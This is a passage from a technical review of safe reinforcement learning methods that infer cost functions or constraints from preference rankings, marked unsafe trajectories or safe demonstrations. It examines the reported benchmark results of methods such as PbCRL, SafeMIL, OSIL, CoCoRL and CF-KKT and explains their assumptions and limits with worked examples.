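The learned costs confirm that the plain method misjudged the budget. In Button, its policy had an average learned cost of −0.51, just inside the learned limit, but its true cost exceeded the budget by 10.78. Prediction accuracy did not reveal this error, since the plain model was correct 82% of the time and PbCRL's model 80%. In Goal, the accuracies were 85% for the plain model and 87% for PbCRL's, a small difference compared with the gap between their policies' true costs.

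To test whether PbCRL succeeds because it learns a more realistic cost distribution, Li and colleagues measured the 2-Wasserstein distance between the learned and true cost distributions. This is how far one distribution would have to shift to become the other, so lower is better. In Goal, the distance was 16.8 for PbCRL and 42.7 for the plain method. PbCRL also had the lower distance in Push and Button.

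The pattern is less clear in a driving task where a car must avoid a blocked road. The distances were almost the same, 5.9 for PbCRL and 6.0 for the plain method, yet only the plain method's policy exceeded its budget. A more realistic cost distribution may explain the navigation results, but something else must explain this difference. PbCRL's policy could have stayed within its budget because the dead zone makes it more cautious.

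The experiments also used unusually favourable data. Li and colleagues generated error-free robot and driving labels from the true costs, and took the recorded trajectories from an agent that used the true cost. They list assuming error-free feedback as a limitation. When they made 10% of the preference labels wrong, PbCRL's distance in Goal rose from 16.8 to 36.8, close to the 38.9 it had with correct labels and no dead zone. At 30%, its distance was 82.8, slightly worse than the plain method's 79.6. They don't report the true costs of policies trained on the noisy labels, so the effect on safety is unknown.

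Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) report in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* that their offline method learned safe, high-return policies for control tasks from both human and simulated feedback.

Li and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a language model with one billion parameters, using Safe RLHF's human labels. With a larger language model as judge, PbCRL had a win rate of 82.1% for harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF. Their win rates for helpfulness were almost equal.

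### Labels that certify the training data

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) use comparisons and budget labels but don't try to learn the size of the costs. They fit a safety score to comparisons of short clips, average it over each recorded trajectory, and keep those that score above a cut-off. They then train a policy on these trajectories by behavioural cloning. To choose the cut-off, they draw 200 trajectories at random and check only whether each one exceeded its budget.

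The procedure starts with the safest-looking 15% of the data, which contains about 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories. If at least a quarter of the trajectories in this selection were unsafe, the chance of finding four or fewer unsafe ones among the 30 would be less than 10%, so the procedure certifies the selection if it finds four or fewer. It then tries larger selections until one fails. If the first one fails, it returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified. The probability that it certifies a selection in which more than a quarter of the trajectories are unsafe is at most 10%, however inaccurate the safety score is.

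Haroon and Fleming certified selections in four of 15 tasks. Their policies stayed within budget in 12 tasks, as did policies cloned only from trajectories that were truly within budget. The certificate covers the training data but not the policy, and it counts unsafe trajectories without measuring their severity. For example, if 75% of the selected trajectories cost 10 and 25% cost 100, the selection could be certified even though its average cost is 32.5, over a budget of 20.

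The results also raise doubts about how much the comparisons contributed. A classifier trained only on the 200 budget labels produced policies that stayed within budget in 11 tasks.

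## Learning a cost from unsafe examples without a full ranking (SafeMIL and OSIL)

PbCRL used 20,000 labelled queries in its robot tasks and trained its policy in the environment. A designer may have neither the labels nor a safe place to experiment, but may have records of things that went wrong. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) gives vehicle accidents and toxic content reported by chatbot users as examples. Its learner receives a fixed data set without rewards or costs, made up of a small set of trajectories labelled unsafe and a larger unlabelled set that mixes safe and unsafe behaviour.

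SafeMIL and OSIL assume that the recorded trajectories, including the unsafe ones, earn high returns. For example, a driver who runs a red light still arrives quickly. The learner can therefore learn the task by imitating the data, and only has to work out which behavior to avoid.

The marks are one-sided anchor labels. They identify some trajectories as over the budget but none as within it, so they would be the same for any budget below the lowest cost among the marked trajectories.

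### Bags of trajectories

Multiple-instance learning is a form of supervised learning in which the labels belong to groups of examples, called bags. In the standard version, a bag is positive if at least one of its members is. One could treat each trajectory as a bag of steps and ask which steps made it unsafe. SafeMIL instead fills its bags with trajectories, and leaves the individual steps to a cost function ĉ(s, a) that gives each step a number between 0 and 1. A bag's score is the average total cost of its K trajectories:

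Score(B) = (1/K) Σ_τ Σ_t γ^t ĉ(s_t, a_t).

Training draws one bag from the marked trajectories and one from the unlabelled ones, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to push the marked bag's score above the unlabelled bag's. If a share α of the unlabelled trajectories is safe, an unlabelled bag of K trajectories contains at least one safe one with probability 1 − (1 − α)^K. For α = 0.2, that probability is 0.2 for a bag of one and 0.89 for a bag of ten. Burnwal and colleagues conclude that the marked bag scores higher with the same probability if unsafe trajectories have similar costs.

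The unsafe trajectories would have to be almost identical for one safe trajectory to make a reliable difference. SafeMIL uses bags of 128, so one safe trajectory lowers a bag's average cost by less than 1%, and ordinary variation among the unsafe trajectories could easily outweigh that. The paper also gives a better argument: the average of a large bag approaches the average of the whole set, which is lower for the unlabelled set because part of it is safe. Averaging also lets SafeMIL train on clips of five or ten steps, even though many clips from an unsafe trajectory are harmless.

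To see which steps receive a high cost, let ρ_N(s, a) be the frequency of a step in the marked data, ρ_U(s, a) its frequency in the unlabelled data and ρ_S(s, a) its frequency in the safe trajectories. If the marked trajectories are typical of all the unsafe ones, then ρ_U = αρ_S + (1 − α)ρ_N, and so

ρ_N − ρ_U = α(ρ_N − ρ_S).

The unsafe trajectories hidden in the unlabelled data shrink the difference but never change its sign. With large bags, the loss is lowest when ĉ is close to 1 wherever the difference is positive and close to 0 elsewhere. The method can therefore find risky steps without step-level labels. But the learned cost measures how typical a step is of the marked data, not how harmful it is. A step that makes up 2% of the marked data and 1% of the unlabelled data approaches the same cost as a crash that occurs only in marked trajectories.

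The calculation also shows that SafeMIL can count unsafe behaviour as safe if the marked examples leave it out. Suppose the marked examples all show drivers running red lights, while some unlabelled drivers follow other cars too closely. Tailgating is then more common in the unlabelled data than in the marked data, so its learned cost goes towards 0 and the policy copies it. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) instead uses demonstrations known to be safe, together with high-scoring ones that may not be. It restricts the policy to state-action pairs that the safe demonstrations cover, so behaviour missing from the labelled data is forbidden.

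SafeMIL turns the cost into a policy by behavioural cloning. Burnwal and colleagues describe a version that copies only trajectories whose learned cost is below a threshold, but their algorithm copies all the unlabelled trajectories with weights

w(τ) = exp(−C(τ)/β),

where C(τ) is the learned total cost and β = 0.5. A trajectory whose cost is higher by 1 gets about one-seventh of the weight. Adding the same amount to every trajectory's cost multiplies all the weights by the same factor and leaves the best policy unchanged, so these weights contain no cost limit. If every recorded trajectory were over budget, SafeMIL would favour the least dangerous ones.

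### OSIL's bound and its missing budget

In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) no longer assume that unlabelled trajectories are either safe or unsafe. They allow any level of cost in the unlabelled data and try to maximise return within a cost budget b.

Since the data contain no rewards, they replace the return with a lower bound. Let π_U be the policy that produced the unlabelled data, π the learned policy and J_R the expected return. Then

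J_R(π) ≥ J_R(π_U) − (2ε/(1 − γ)) √D,

where ε is the most that a single action can raise or lower π's expected return in any state. D is the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies in any state, a measure of how differently they choose actions that is zero when they agree.

In the proof, the gap in return is the discounted sum, along π_U's trajectories, of the advantage of its actions over π's. The average advantage in a state is at most 2ε times the probability that the two policies choose differently, and that probability is at most √D. Summing over the discounted steps gives the bound.

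If γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, a divergence of 0.01 can lower the return by at most 20. At a divergence of 2.25, the possible loss is 300, which was the entire return of the running robot in the D-REX example. The bound is therefore useful only for a policy that stays close to the data. A robot that must slow down to obey a speed limit has to act differently from the fast recordings in many states, so the bound guarantees little about its return. The bound also gives no reason to expect a higher return than the demonstrations had. Burnwal and colleagues treat J_R(π_U) as the maximum achievable return, so they give up the goal that motivated T-REX, which was to outperform the demonstrator.

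Maximising the bound means minimising the divergence. In practice, OSIL minimises the average over recorded states instead of the maximum, which amounts to behavioural cloning. The constrained problem becomes

minimise −E[log π(a|s)] subject to E[Q(s₀, π(s₀))] ≤ b,

where Q(s₀, a) is the predicted future cost of taking action a in the starting state s₀ and then following π.

OSIL learns the cost behind Q from comparisons that rank each marked clip as higher in cost than an unlabelled one. A second loss term gives steps from the same clip similar internal representations. Burnwal and colleagues call the output, a number between 0 and 1, the likelihood that a step is undesirable. The loss doesn't make an output of 0.3 mean a 30% chance, though, because it depends only on cost differences between clips of equal length.

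The budget b disappears before training starts. The policy minimises

−E[log π(a|s)] + λ E[Q(s₀, π(s₀))].

Instead of adjusting λ to meet b, OSIL sets it to

λ = λ₀ / mean[exp(Q(s₀, a₀) − Q(s₀, π(s₀)))],

where a₀ is the recorded action. If the policy's actions have a predicted cost 1 higher than the recorded ones, λ is 2.7 times λ₀, and if the cost is 1 lower, λ is 0.37 times λ₀. The standard of comparison is thus the recorded behaviour and not a budget. How cautious the policy becomes depends on λ₀, which Burnwal and colleagues set to 0.01 for speed-limit tasks and 0.005 for navigation. They found the results sensitive to this choice, and a user without true costs would have no clear way to make it.

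### Six tasks with hidden costs

SafeMIL and OSIL take their data from the same six tasks in a public collection. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built the collection by training policies under many different cost limits and recording more than 75,000 trajectories in 38 simulated tasks. Three of the six tasks have speed limits, and the other three (Goal, Button and Circle) involve navigation. PbCRL was also tested on versions of Goal and Button. In Circle, a small robot has to circle inside boundaries.

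The researchers selected trajectories by their true returns and costs, then deleted both values. Each method received 50 marked trajectories. SafeMIL also received 200 unlabelled ones, drawn only from the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of the data, so it did not have to handle intermediate costs. OSIL's unlabelled set included every trajectory with a sufficiently high return (673 in Circle). The table gives the average return, then the average cost.

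| Task | SafeMIL, safe | SafeMIL, marked unsafe | OSIL, unlabelled | OSIL, marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,502 / 12.1 | 2,941 / 324.7 | 2,810 / 125.3 | 4,007 / 616.0 |
| Swimmer | 129.0 / 9.9 | 209.9 / 166.6 | 157.8 / 110.4 | 202.1 / 155.4 |
| Ant | 1,865 / 16.5 | 2,865 / 221.3 | 2,615 / 122.1 | 2,927 / 460.0 |
| Circle | 39.2 / 12.0 | 50.2 / 255.1 | 43.8 / 130.2 | 47.9 / 248.0 |
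| Goal | 22.7 / 12.0 | 23.0 / 88.0 | 20.5 / 39.3 | 23.3 / 84.3 |
| Button | 27.7 / 12.5 | 30.1 / 174.2 | 27.2 / 85.0 | 30.7 / 169.4 |

The baselines for SafeMIL included plain cloning of the unlabelled data and SafeDICE, a 2023 method that estimates how often a safe policy would visit each state and action. Another baseline trained a T-REX reward to rank unlabelled trajectories above marked ones, then used that reward to weight the cloning. In the next table, a return of 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs. The second number is the policy's cost minus the reference policy's cost.

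| Task | Plain cloning | SafeDICE | T-REX ranking | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.97 / 14.72 | 0.97 / 6.91 | 0.96 / 9.28 | 0.99 / 1.19 |
| Swimmer | 0.87 / 89.79 | 0.88 / 142.58 | 0.80 / 60.43 | 0.87 / 10.16 |
| Ant | 1.00 / 38.51 | 1.01 / 40.96 | 0.99 / 25.68 | 0.95 / 0.86 |
| Circle | 1.08 / 83.38 | 1.04 / 65.36 | 0.88 / 4.83 | 0.94 / 39.18 |
| Goal | 1.70 / 10.33 | 1.75 / 11.08 | 1.59 / 10.97 | 1.46 / 5.61 |
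| Button | 1.02 / −10.69 | 1.08 / −11.07 | 0.90 / −15.14 | 0.95 / −10.26 |

SafeMIL clearly did best under speed limits, with almost no loss of return. Its navigation results were mixed, as the ranking baseline was much safer in Circle and SafeMIL was no safer than plain cloning in Button. In Goal, SafeMIL's cost exceeded the reference by 5.61 on average but by 40.72 in the worst fifth of runs.

Burnwal and colleagues report that SafeMIL's median performance is 3.7 times better than the best competitor's. This figure means little, because they subtracted the reference policy's cost from each method's cost before taking the ratio. If the reference cost in Walker2d were 20, for example, the full costs would be 26.91 for SafeDICE and 21.19 for SafeMIL, a ratio of only 1.3. They do not report the reference costs, so readers cannot tell from the results whether any policy would meet a particular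 budget.

Using bags accounts for part of the gain. In Swimmer, costs fell as the bag size rose from 1 towards 128, then levelled off. In Goal, bag size made little difference. Weighting individual steps instead of whole trajectories gave similar results in both tasks.

OSIL's experiments include a ranking baseline of the same kind, which was safer overall than plain cloning and SafeDICE but less safe than OSIL. OSIL's average cost above its own reference policy was nearly 2.8 times better than the best competitor's. Burnwal and colleagues object that the ranking approach assumes the unlabelled trajectories are safe, but their own cost model trains on the same comparisons, with the same wrong labels. OSIL's advantage must therefore come from its other parts, such as the prediction of future cost and the loss term for similar representations, which lowered costs in every task except Swimmer.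 Burnwal and colleagues did not compare OSIL with SafeMIL.

Burnwal and colleagues also replaced the learned cost with the true one. In tasks with speed limits, the policies performed almost identically. In Circle, the true cost led to a better policy, while in Goal and Button, the learned cost kept costs low but reduced the return. They also tested sets of 50, 20, 10 and 5 marked examples in Circle. The policy was less safe with fewer examples, which they attribute to poorer coverage of unsafe behaviour.

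### Could noise supply the unsafe examples?

A designer with no recorded unsafe behaviour might try to generate some the way D-REX generates poor demonstrations, by adding random actions to a copied policy and treating the noisiest runs as the most dangerous. SafeMIL and OSIL both reject noise injection for their setting because it requires running the policy. A simulator removes that objection, but noisier runs must still actually be more dangerous.

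Direct evidence of how much cost a random policy incurs is hard to find. SafeMIL and OSIL both use a random policy's return as the zero of their scales, but neither reports its cost. The nearest published results concern weak or partly trained policies. In *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, some trained agents in car navigation tasks had negative returns and average costs between about 23 and 52, while others with negative returns had costs between about 10 and 20. Failure at the task is evidently a poor guide to how much danger an agent causes.

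*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) reports that a robot arm without a safety shield had a safety-critical collision in about 20% of episodes. The paper describes the unshielded arm as too dangerous to deploy, especially early in training. This fits the idea that poor control causes collisions near people.

Results from *HASARD*, a set of tasks based on the video game Doom, suggest the opposite (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025). The agent trained only for reward had the highest cost in every task. In the hardest version of a task where the agent collects health items and should avoid poison, it earned a reward of 53.16 at a cost of 68.27. An agent penalized for cost earned a reward of 0.01 at a cost of 0.02, so it collected almost no health items or poison. Early random exploration led to frequent collisions with walls, but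 these carry no cost in this task.

None of these studies varied the noise level of a fixed policy and measured its cost, so the rest of the answer is inference.

Under a speed limit, noise probably reverses the order. Suppose the legged robot runs at 3 metres per second where the limit is 2, and making 40% of its actions random slows it to 1.5. Only the clean run breaks the limit. A cost trained to rank the noisy run as more dangerous would penalise slow, unsteady movement and favour speeding. The data above fit this pattern, since the marked trajectories in all three speed-limit tasks have higher average returns than the safe or unlabelled ones. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also finds that the highest returns in most of its running and circling data sets come with high costs, though the trend is weak in one.

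Near obstacles, adding noise can first raise the cost and then lower it. Suppose a careful robot passes ten obstacles without touching any. If a share η of its actions are random, it reaches only 10(1 − η) obstacles and hits each of those with probability η/2. The expected number of collisions is then 5η(1 − η), which rises from 0 to 1.25 at 50% noise and falls back to 0 at 100%, because a robot that acts entirely at random never reaches an obstacle. Ranking these runs by noise level therefore orders their costs correctly up to 50% noise and in reverse above that.

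Even correctly ordered runs may make poor examples. In Circle and Goal, Burnwal and colleagues replaced the marked trajectories with ones that had high costs and low returns, as very noisy runs often would. They also added low-return trajectories to the unlabelled data. No method they tested learned a safe policy. They explain that a few examples cannot cover the many ways a robot can fail at a task. Random behaviour may also be a slow way to find danger. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) varied the movements of a simulated person near a mobile robot, and in most test configurations random movements caused significantly fewer collisions than a trained search did.

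Noise level can therefore be used to rank runs by danger when the copied policy is careful, the danger comes from losing control, and the noise is mild enough that the robot still reaches the hazards. When the danger comes from pursuing the task too fast or too greedily, the ranking is backwards, because noise makes the policy worse at pursuing the task and so makes the runs safer. A designer can check for this before training on the ranking by having someone judge the safety of a few simulated runs at each noise level.

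## Learning constraints from safe demonstrations only

If every demonstration is safe, PBICRL has no violations to learn from. A learner then needs a further assumption to conclude anything about behaviour outside the demonstrations.

One family of methods assumes that the demonstrator pursued a known objective as efficiently as the rules allowed, so any more efficient behavior must have been forbidden. A second family assumes only that the demonstrations were safe, but requires the safety cost to be a weighted sum of known features.

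### Cheaper routes that nobody took

Suppose an expert who minimises distance steers a robot across a room along a 12-metre curve, although a straight line would be 10 metres. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) give an algorithm to infer which parts of the straight line are off limits. The designer supplies the task cost (here, distance), the robot's dynamics and control limits, and the start and goal. The algorithm samples trajectories that satisfy the dynamics and control limits, have the same start and goal, and have a lower task cost than the demonstration. Each one must break the unknown constraint, so it can serve as an unsafe example even though no robot followed it.

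The sampler starts from one cheaper trajectory, changes it by a random amount in a random direction while keeping it cheaper and physically possible, and repeats. The algorithm then divides the space into cells and looks for labels O(z), with 1 for a forbidden cell and 0 for an allowed one, that satisfy an integer program:

Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells on each demonstration,

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells on each cheaper trajectory.

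If the straight line crosses cells A, B and C, at least one of them is forbidden, which rules out only one of the eight possible labellings. If another demonstration passes through A and C, then B must be forbidden. To find every cell that must be forbidden, the algorithm labels each cell in turn as allowed and checks whether the program still has a solution. If it has none, the cell belongs to the guaranteed unsafe set.

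A long trajectory gives little information because any of its cells could be forbidden. Chou and colleagues therefore also vary short stretches of a demonstration and leave the rest unchanged. If only one point moves, the new point must be forbidden.

A five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden region illustrates the gain. Before any demonstrations, there are 2^25 possible regions, or about 34 million. Four safe demonstrations leave 256, and adding the lower-cost trajectories leaves three. No further task could distinguish these three, because no task has a lower-cost route whose safety depends on just one of the two uncertain cells.

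### How far an optimal demonstrator's data reach

Chou and colleagues prove that a learner can identify only the outer layer of a forbidden region with certainty. To identify which point makes a trajectory unsafe, the learner must know that every other point on it is safe, including the points just before and after. If the robot moves at most Δx per step, the unsafe point is within Δx of a safe one, so it lies no deeper than Δx inside the region.

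This limit matters because the layer the learner finds usually has gaps. If the layer were complete, the limit would do little harm, because a robot with the same maximum step could not get past the layer without landing in it. When the task cost is distance, no path is shorter than a straight line, so a demonstration that runs straight along a wall provides no evidence of the wall. In the experiments, the guaranteed unsafe set tended to be much smaller than the true region.

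The algorithm also guarantees only that the cells it marks are forbidden. Unmarked cells may be forbidden too, so a planner that avoids only the marked ones could still enter a forbidden cell. To fill in the missing cells, Chou and colleagues add a preference for giving neighbouring cells the same label. This recovered a U-shaped region exactly in one simulation, but the result depends on the preference and is no longer guaranteed.

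Even the marked cells are certain only under further conditions. For a robot that moves continuously, each cell must be entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and the algorithm must record a point in every cell that a lower-cost trajectory crosses. If it skips cells, it can mark a safe cell as unsafe, with an error of at most the robot's top speed multiplied by the duration of the sampled stretch. In a test with a simulated car that moved one unit per second, the longest stretch lasted 14.1 seconds, so the theorem allows errors of 14 units or more. Chou and colleagues found this bound very pessimistic in practice.

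### Demonstrators who waste effort

If the expert drove 12 metres when the shortest safe route was 11, an 11.5-metre route might also be safe, and the algorithm would wrongly treat it as a violation. Chou and colleagues correct for this with a bound δ on the demonstration's suboptimality. If the demonstration's cost c is at most 1 + δ times the optimal safe cost, only trajectories that cost less than c/(1 + δ) are certainly unsafe.

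With δ = 0.1, the cut-off is 10.9 metres, so the straight line still counts as unsafe. With δ = 0.25, the cut-off is 9.6 metres, and no route is that short, so the demonstration no longer shows that any route is unsafe.

A less strict version assigns each trajectory a probability of being unsafe. In a driving simulator, people steered a car around a box and between trees. The method treated trajectories that cost less than 0.9c, where c is the demonstration's cost, as certainly unsafe, and lowered the assumed probability of a violation linearly from 1 at 0.9c to 0 at c. The learned map had the largest error of all the experiments, which Chou and colleagues expected because some labels could be wrong. The designer also has to guess the 10% margin, because measuring it would require knowing the best safe route, which depends on the unknown constraint.

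### Mixtures of safe policies (CoCoRL)

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoCoRL, a method that learns constraints from several safe policies. These policies may have different aims, as when some drivers turn left and others turn right at the same junction. The method needs neither an optimal demonstrator nor a known objective.

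CoCoRL assumes that each safety cost is a weighted sum of known features, c_j(s, a) = w_j·φ(s, a), with unknown weights w_j. The expected total cost of a policy is then J_j(π) = w_j·Φ_π, where Φ_π is its expected feature counts. Suppose the counts of a new policy are a weighted average of those of k safe policies, so that Φ_π = Σ λ_i Φ_i, where the λ_i are non-negative and add up to 1. Then

J_j(π) = w_j·Σ λ_i Φ_i = Σ λ_i J_j(π_i) ≤ Σ λ_i d_j = d_j.

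The new policy therefore stays within every budget d_j, even though the learner knows neither the budgets nor the weights. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the demonstrated feature counts. For points on a page, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

Suppose the two features are seconds of fast driving and seconds spent close to another car. Three safe drivers average (2, 8), (8, 2) and (2, 2), which form the corners of a triangle. A policy at (4, 4) is the average of all three, so it must be safe. A policy at (6, 6) lies outside the triangle, although it involves less fast driving than one demonstration and less time close to another car than another. The demonstrations fit both a rule that limits the sum of the two numbers to 14, which would allow (6, 6), and a rule that limits it to 10, which would forbid it.

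CoCoRL also excludes (1, 1), since it doesn't assume that less of either feature is safer. On a motorway, for instance, driving too slowly can be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues prove that no set larger than the hull is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions, because the edges of the hull could be the true constraints. CoCoRL turns each edge into a cost with a budget, then runs an ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm with these constraints.

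The choice of features determines whether the guarantee is valid. Suppose two safe drivers pass an obstacle, one 2 metres to its left and the other 2 metres to its right. If the only feature is sideways position, the average of their feature counts matches a car that drives into the obstacle. The proof doesn't apply here, because the danger of a collision is not a linear function of sideways position. If each cell of a grid has its own feature, any cost assigned per cell is linear in the features and the proof holds. But then every policy in the hull avoids all cells that no demonstration entered. CoCoRL can therefore go beyond the visited states only when the designer supplies features that represent new states in the same way as visited ones.

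The proof also uses exact feature counts, which a learner has to estimate from recordings. Lindner and colleagues give a formula for how many recordings keep any overrun below ε with high probability, but their proof leaves out a square in a standard inequality. For costs between 0 and 1 per step, the inequality requires about

ln(mk/p) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)

recordings of each policy, for m constraints, k policies and a failure probability p. With one constraint, ten policies, p = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and ε = 5, that is about 1,060 recordings, while the published formula gives 53 if there are five features. Few people could repeat one way of driving a thousand times.

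### The price in return

On 10-by-10 grids that limited how often an agent could visit certain cells, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, while three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning did not, including one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards. Lindner and colleagues give a small example of why a learned penalty can fail. An agent has two actions and may use each at most half the time, so the only safe policy is an even mix. A penalty can make this mix optimal only if both actions earn the same reward after the penalty is subtracted. A penalty that achieves this when both actions earn 1 cannot also achieve it when one earns 0 and the other earns 1.

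In a simulated road junction, CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to reach a high return. With fewer, the hull was small and the optimiser sometimes failed to find any policy inside it. CoCoRL then fell back on a controller that stops before the junction, which is safe but earns no reward. Every policy the optimiser found inside the hull was safe.

CoCoRL also stayed safe when Lindner and colleagues replaced the cautious drivers around the car with aggressive ones, while copies of the demonstrated policies became unsafe. The copies repeat the same actions in the new traffic, but CoCoRL searches for new actions that keep the feature counts within the hull.

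The hull also limits how far CoCoRL can outperform its demonstrators. If the new task's reward is linear in the same features, the best point in the hull is always a corner, and each corner is a demonstrated policy, so CoCoRL does no better than picking the most suitable demonstration. It can do better only if the reward depends on something the hull does not constrain, which is presumably why it could learn to drive straight on from demonstrations of left and right turns.

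### Simulated violations from a learned model (CF-KKT)

The 2018 method needs an exact model of how the robot moves. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) introduces CF-KKT, which learns a model from the safe demonstrations. CF-KKT takes 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration, randomly changes the actions and uses the model to predict what would follow. If the changed actions have a higher predicted return than the demonstrated ones, CF-KKT treats the result as an unsafe example and trains a neural network to give it a high cost. The comparison includes an estimate of the reward still to come, so that a short-term gain with bad consequences doesn't count as an improvement.

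Zhang and colleagues prove that such an example must contain a violation if the demonstrator is optimal and both the model and the estimate of later reward are exact. They do not expect these conditions to hold exactly, and use the comparison as a rule of thumb. The model was trained only on safe behaviour, so its predictions are least reliable near violations. The proof shows only that at least one step is a violation, but CF-KKT raises the average cost of all 24 steps, so it can also assign a high cost to safe states.

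The method is named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the solution to a constrained optimization problem. Under these conditions, if a small change of action would earn more reward and the demonstrator doesn't make it, the change must be blocked by a constraint that is exactly at its limit. A constraint that is not at its limit drops out of the equations, so the method can locate a boundary only where the demonstrator reached it.

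In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues used these conditions to estimate a position limit from a single expert trajectory, with the designer already knowing that the constraint was a position limit. The robots had to stay above −3. The estimate was −2.98 for HalfCheetah and −2.05 for Ant, whose demonstrations fitted the optimality conditions less well. The estimate for Ant was stricter than the true limit, so obeying it would still be safe.

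In the main tests, a network had to learn constraints of unknown form. The table shows how many steps in 1,000 broke the true constraint, averaged over ten seeds. ICSDICE is a 2024 method that also learns from recordings that may contain violations.

| Robot and hidden constraint | CF-KKT | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 2.8 | 87.5 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 15.3 | 82.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 17.6 | 110.6 |
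| HalfCheetah, position | 54.3 | 83.0 |
| Walker2d, forward speed | 74.3 | 170.1 |

CF-KKT had fewer violations in every task, but the Walker2d policy still broke its speed limit in 7% of steps. The policies learned from both the safe data and 200,000 steps of lower-quality recordings, which had been filtered with the learned constraint to remove steps it marked as unsafe.

The results also depend on knowing the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a learned approximation, violations of Ant's joint-speed constraint rose from 15.3 to 89.4. Also training the approximation to match the true reward's gradient reduced violations to 67.0, but computing that gradient requires knowing the reward.

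In four simulated mazes, routes planned with CF-KKT's constraint were in forbidden areas for 4.2% to 9.3% of steps, compared with 14.0% to 20.9% for ICSDICE. The controller caused some of these violations by cutting corners. Even with the true map, it was in forbidden areas for up to 6.0% of steps.

CF-KKT's maps also overlapped better with the true forbidden areas. The shared area averaged 0.707 of the area covered by either, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE. For this measurement, however, Zhang and colleagues marked the highest-cost 15% of each map as forbidden, so the scores measure how well each method learned the region's shape, but not whether it would put the boundary in the right place by itself.

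### Treating unfamiliar states as dangerous (SafeQIL)

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) introduces SafeQIL, which treats states that look unlike the demonstrations as probably unsafe instead of inferring a constraint. A classifier estimates the probability that a state came from a demonstration, and the agent receives a penalty that grows as this probability falls. SafeQIL also pushes the estimated future return in an unfamiliar state below that of a similar demonstrated state, so that a large but uncertain reward doesn't lead the agent away from the demonstrated states.

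Papadopoulos and Vouros prove a bound of this kind for a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers, but SafeQIL uses probabilities, and they say the bound may fail in that case. The agent also observes the task reward and learns by trial and error in the environment, so it can break constraints during training.

The experiments used 40 recorded human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, and none of the demonstrations incurred any cost. Each table cell gives the average return, then the average cost. The last column gives the results for an agent trained only for reward.

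| Task | Human | SafeQIL | Reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 11.39 / 0 | 5.27 / 34.22 | 27.47 / 49.15 |
| Circle | 24.28 / 0 | 27.06 / 29.28 | 58.81 / 392.20 |
| Button | 14.11 / 0 | −3.81 / 70.11 | 19.49 / 299.27 |
| Push | 7.46 / 0 | −0.62 / 57.20 | 1.50 / 245.36 |

SafeQIL was much safer than the reward-only agent in three tasks and somewhat safer in Goal. But in every task except Circle, it was less safe and less successful than the people it learned from. Its cost in Button varied by about 73 across the three seeds, which is more than its average cost in that task.

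The limit on future returns may not be what reduces the cost. Without it, the average cost in Goal was slightly lower, at 29.02, but varied more between seeds, by 14.03 instead of 2.71.

### Optimal behaviour or linear costs

Checking that a demonstration was safe is easier than checking that it was optimal. An observer can see whether a driver hit anything, but has to know the best safe route to tell whether the driver wasted time. Methods that assume optimality also need the right objective. If a driver takes a longer road for the view and the method's objective includes only distance, the method will infer that the shorter road is forbidden.

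Such mistakes usually make a robot too cautious, because it treats safe behaviour as a violation. A mistake in CoCoRL's features can be more dangerous. If the safety cost depends on ice but no feature records it, the hull can include a policy that drives fast on an icy road.

The two assumptions can also be combined. Lindner and colleagues show that if the demonstrators are optimal and their unknown rewards are linear in the features, some policies outside the hull are certainly unsafe, such as (1.5, 9) in the driving example. Any linear reward that ranks (2, 8) above the other two demonstrations ranks (1.5, 9) higher still, so the driver at (2, 8) would have chosen it if it had been allowed. The safety of (6, 6) remains undetermined even under both assumptions, although a cost function extrapolated from the same data would still assign it a cost.

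## Where the boundary falls when the data stop short of it

A learned cost function assigns a value to every behaviour, including behaviour far outside the demonstrations, where the value depends on how the function extrapolates. A ranking contains very little information about that. A constructed example with a single feature shows how far apart different extrapolations can place the boundary.

### One ranking, three speed limits

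Suppose a delivery robot has made four runs at constant speeds of 2, 4, 6 and 8 kilometres per hour, and a person has ranked the slower runs as safer. The safety budget is 10. The table gives three cost functions that fit the ranking, with the cost of each run and the speed at which the cost reaches the budget.

| Cost at speed v | v = 2 | v = 4 | v = 6 | v = 8 | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
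| v | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| v²/8 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 | 8.9 |
| 8√(v/8) | 4 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 8 | 12.5 |

If the true cost is v²/8 but the learner infers 8√(v/8), the robot will drive at 12.5 and incur a true cost of 19.5, almost twice the budget. If the learner makes the opposite mistake, the robot will drive at 8.9 when 12.5 would have been acceptable. More runs between 2 and 8 would not help, because all three costs rise with speed and so give the same ranking.

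The example makes the learner's task easier because all three costs equal 8 at a speed of 8. A ranking alone would not determine that value. For instance, doubling the first cost would preserve the ranking but lower the limit to 5.

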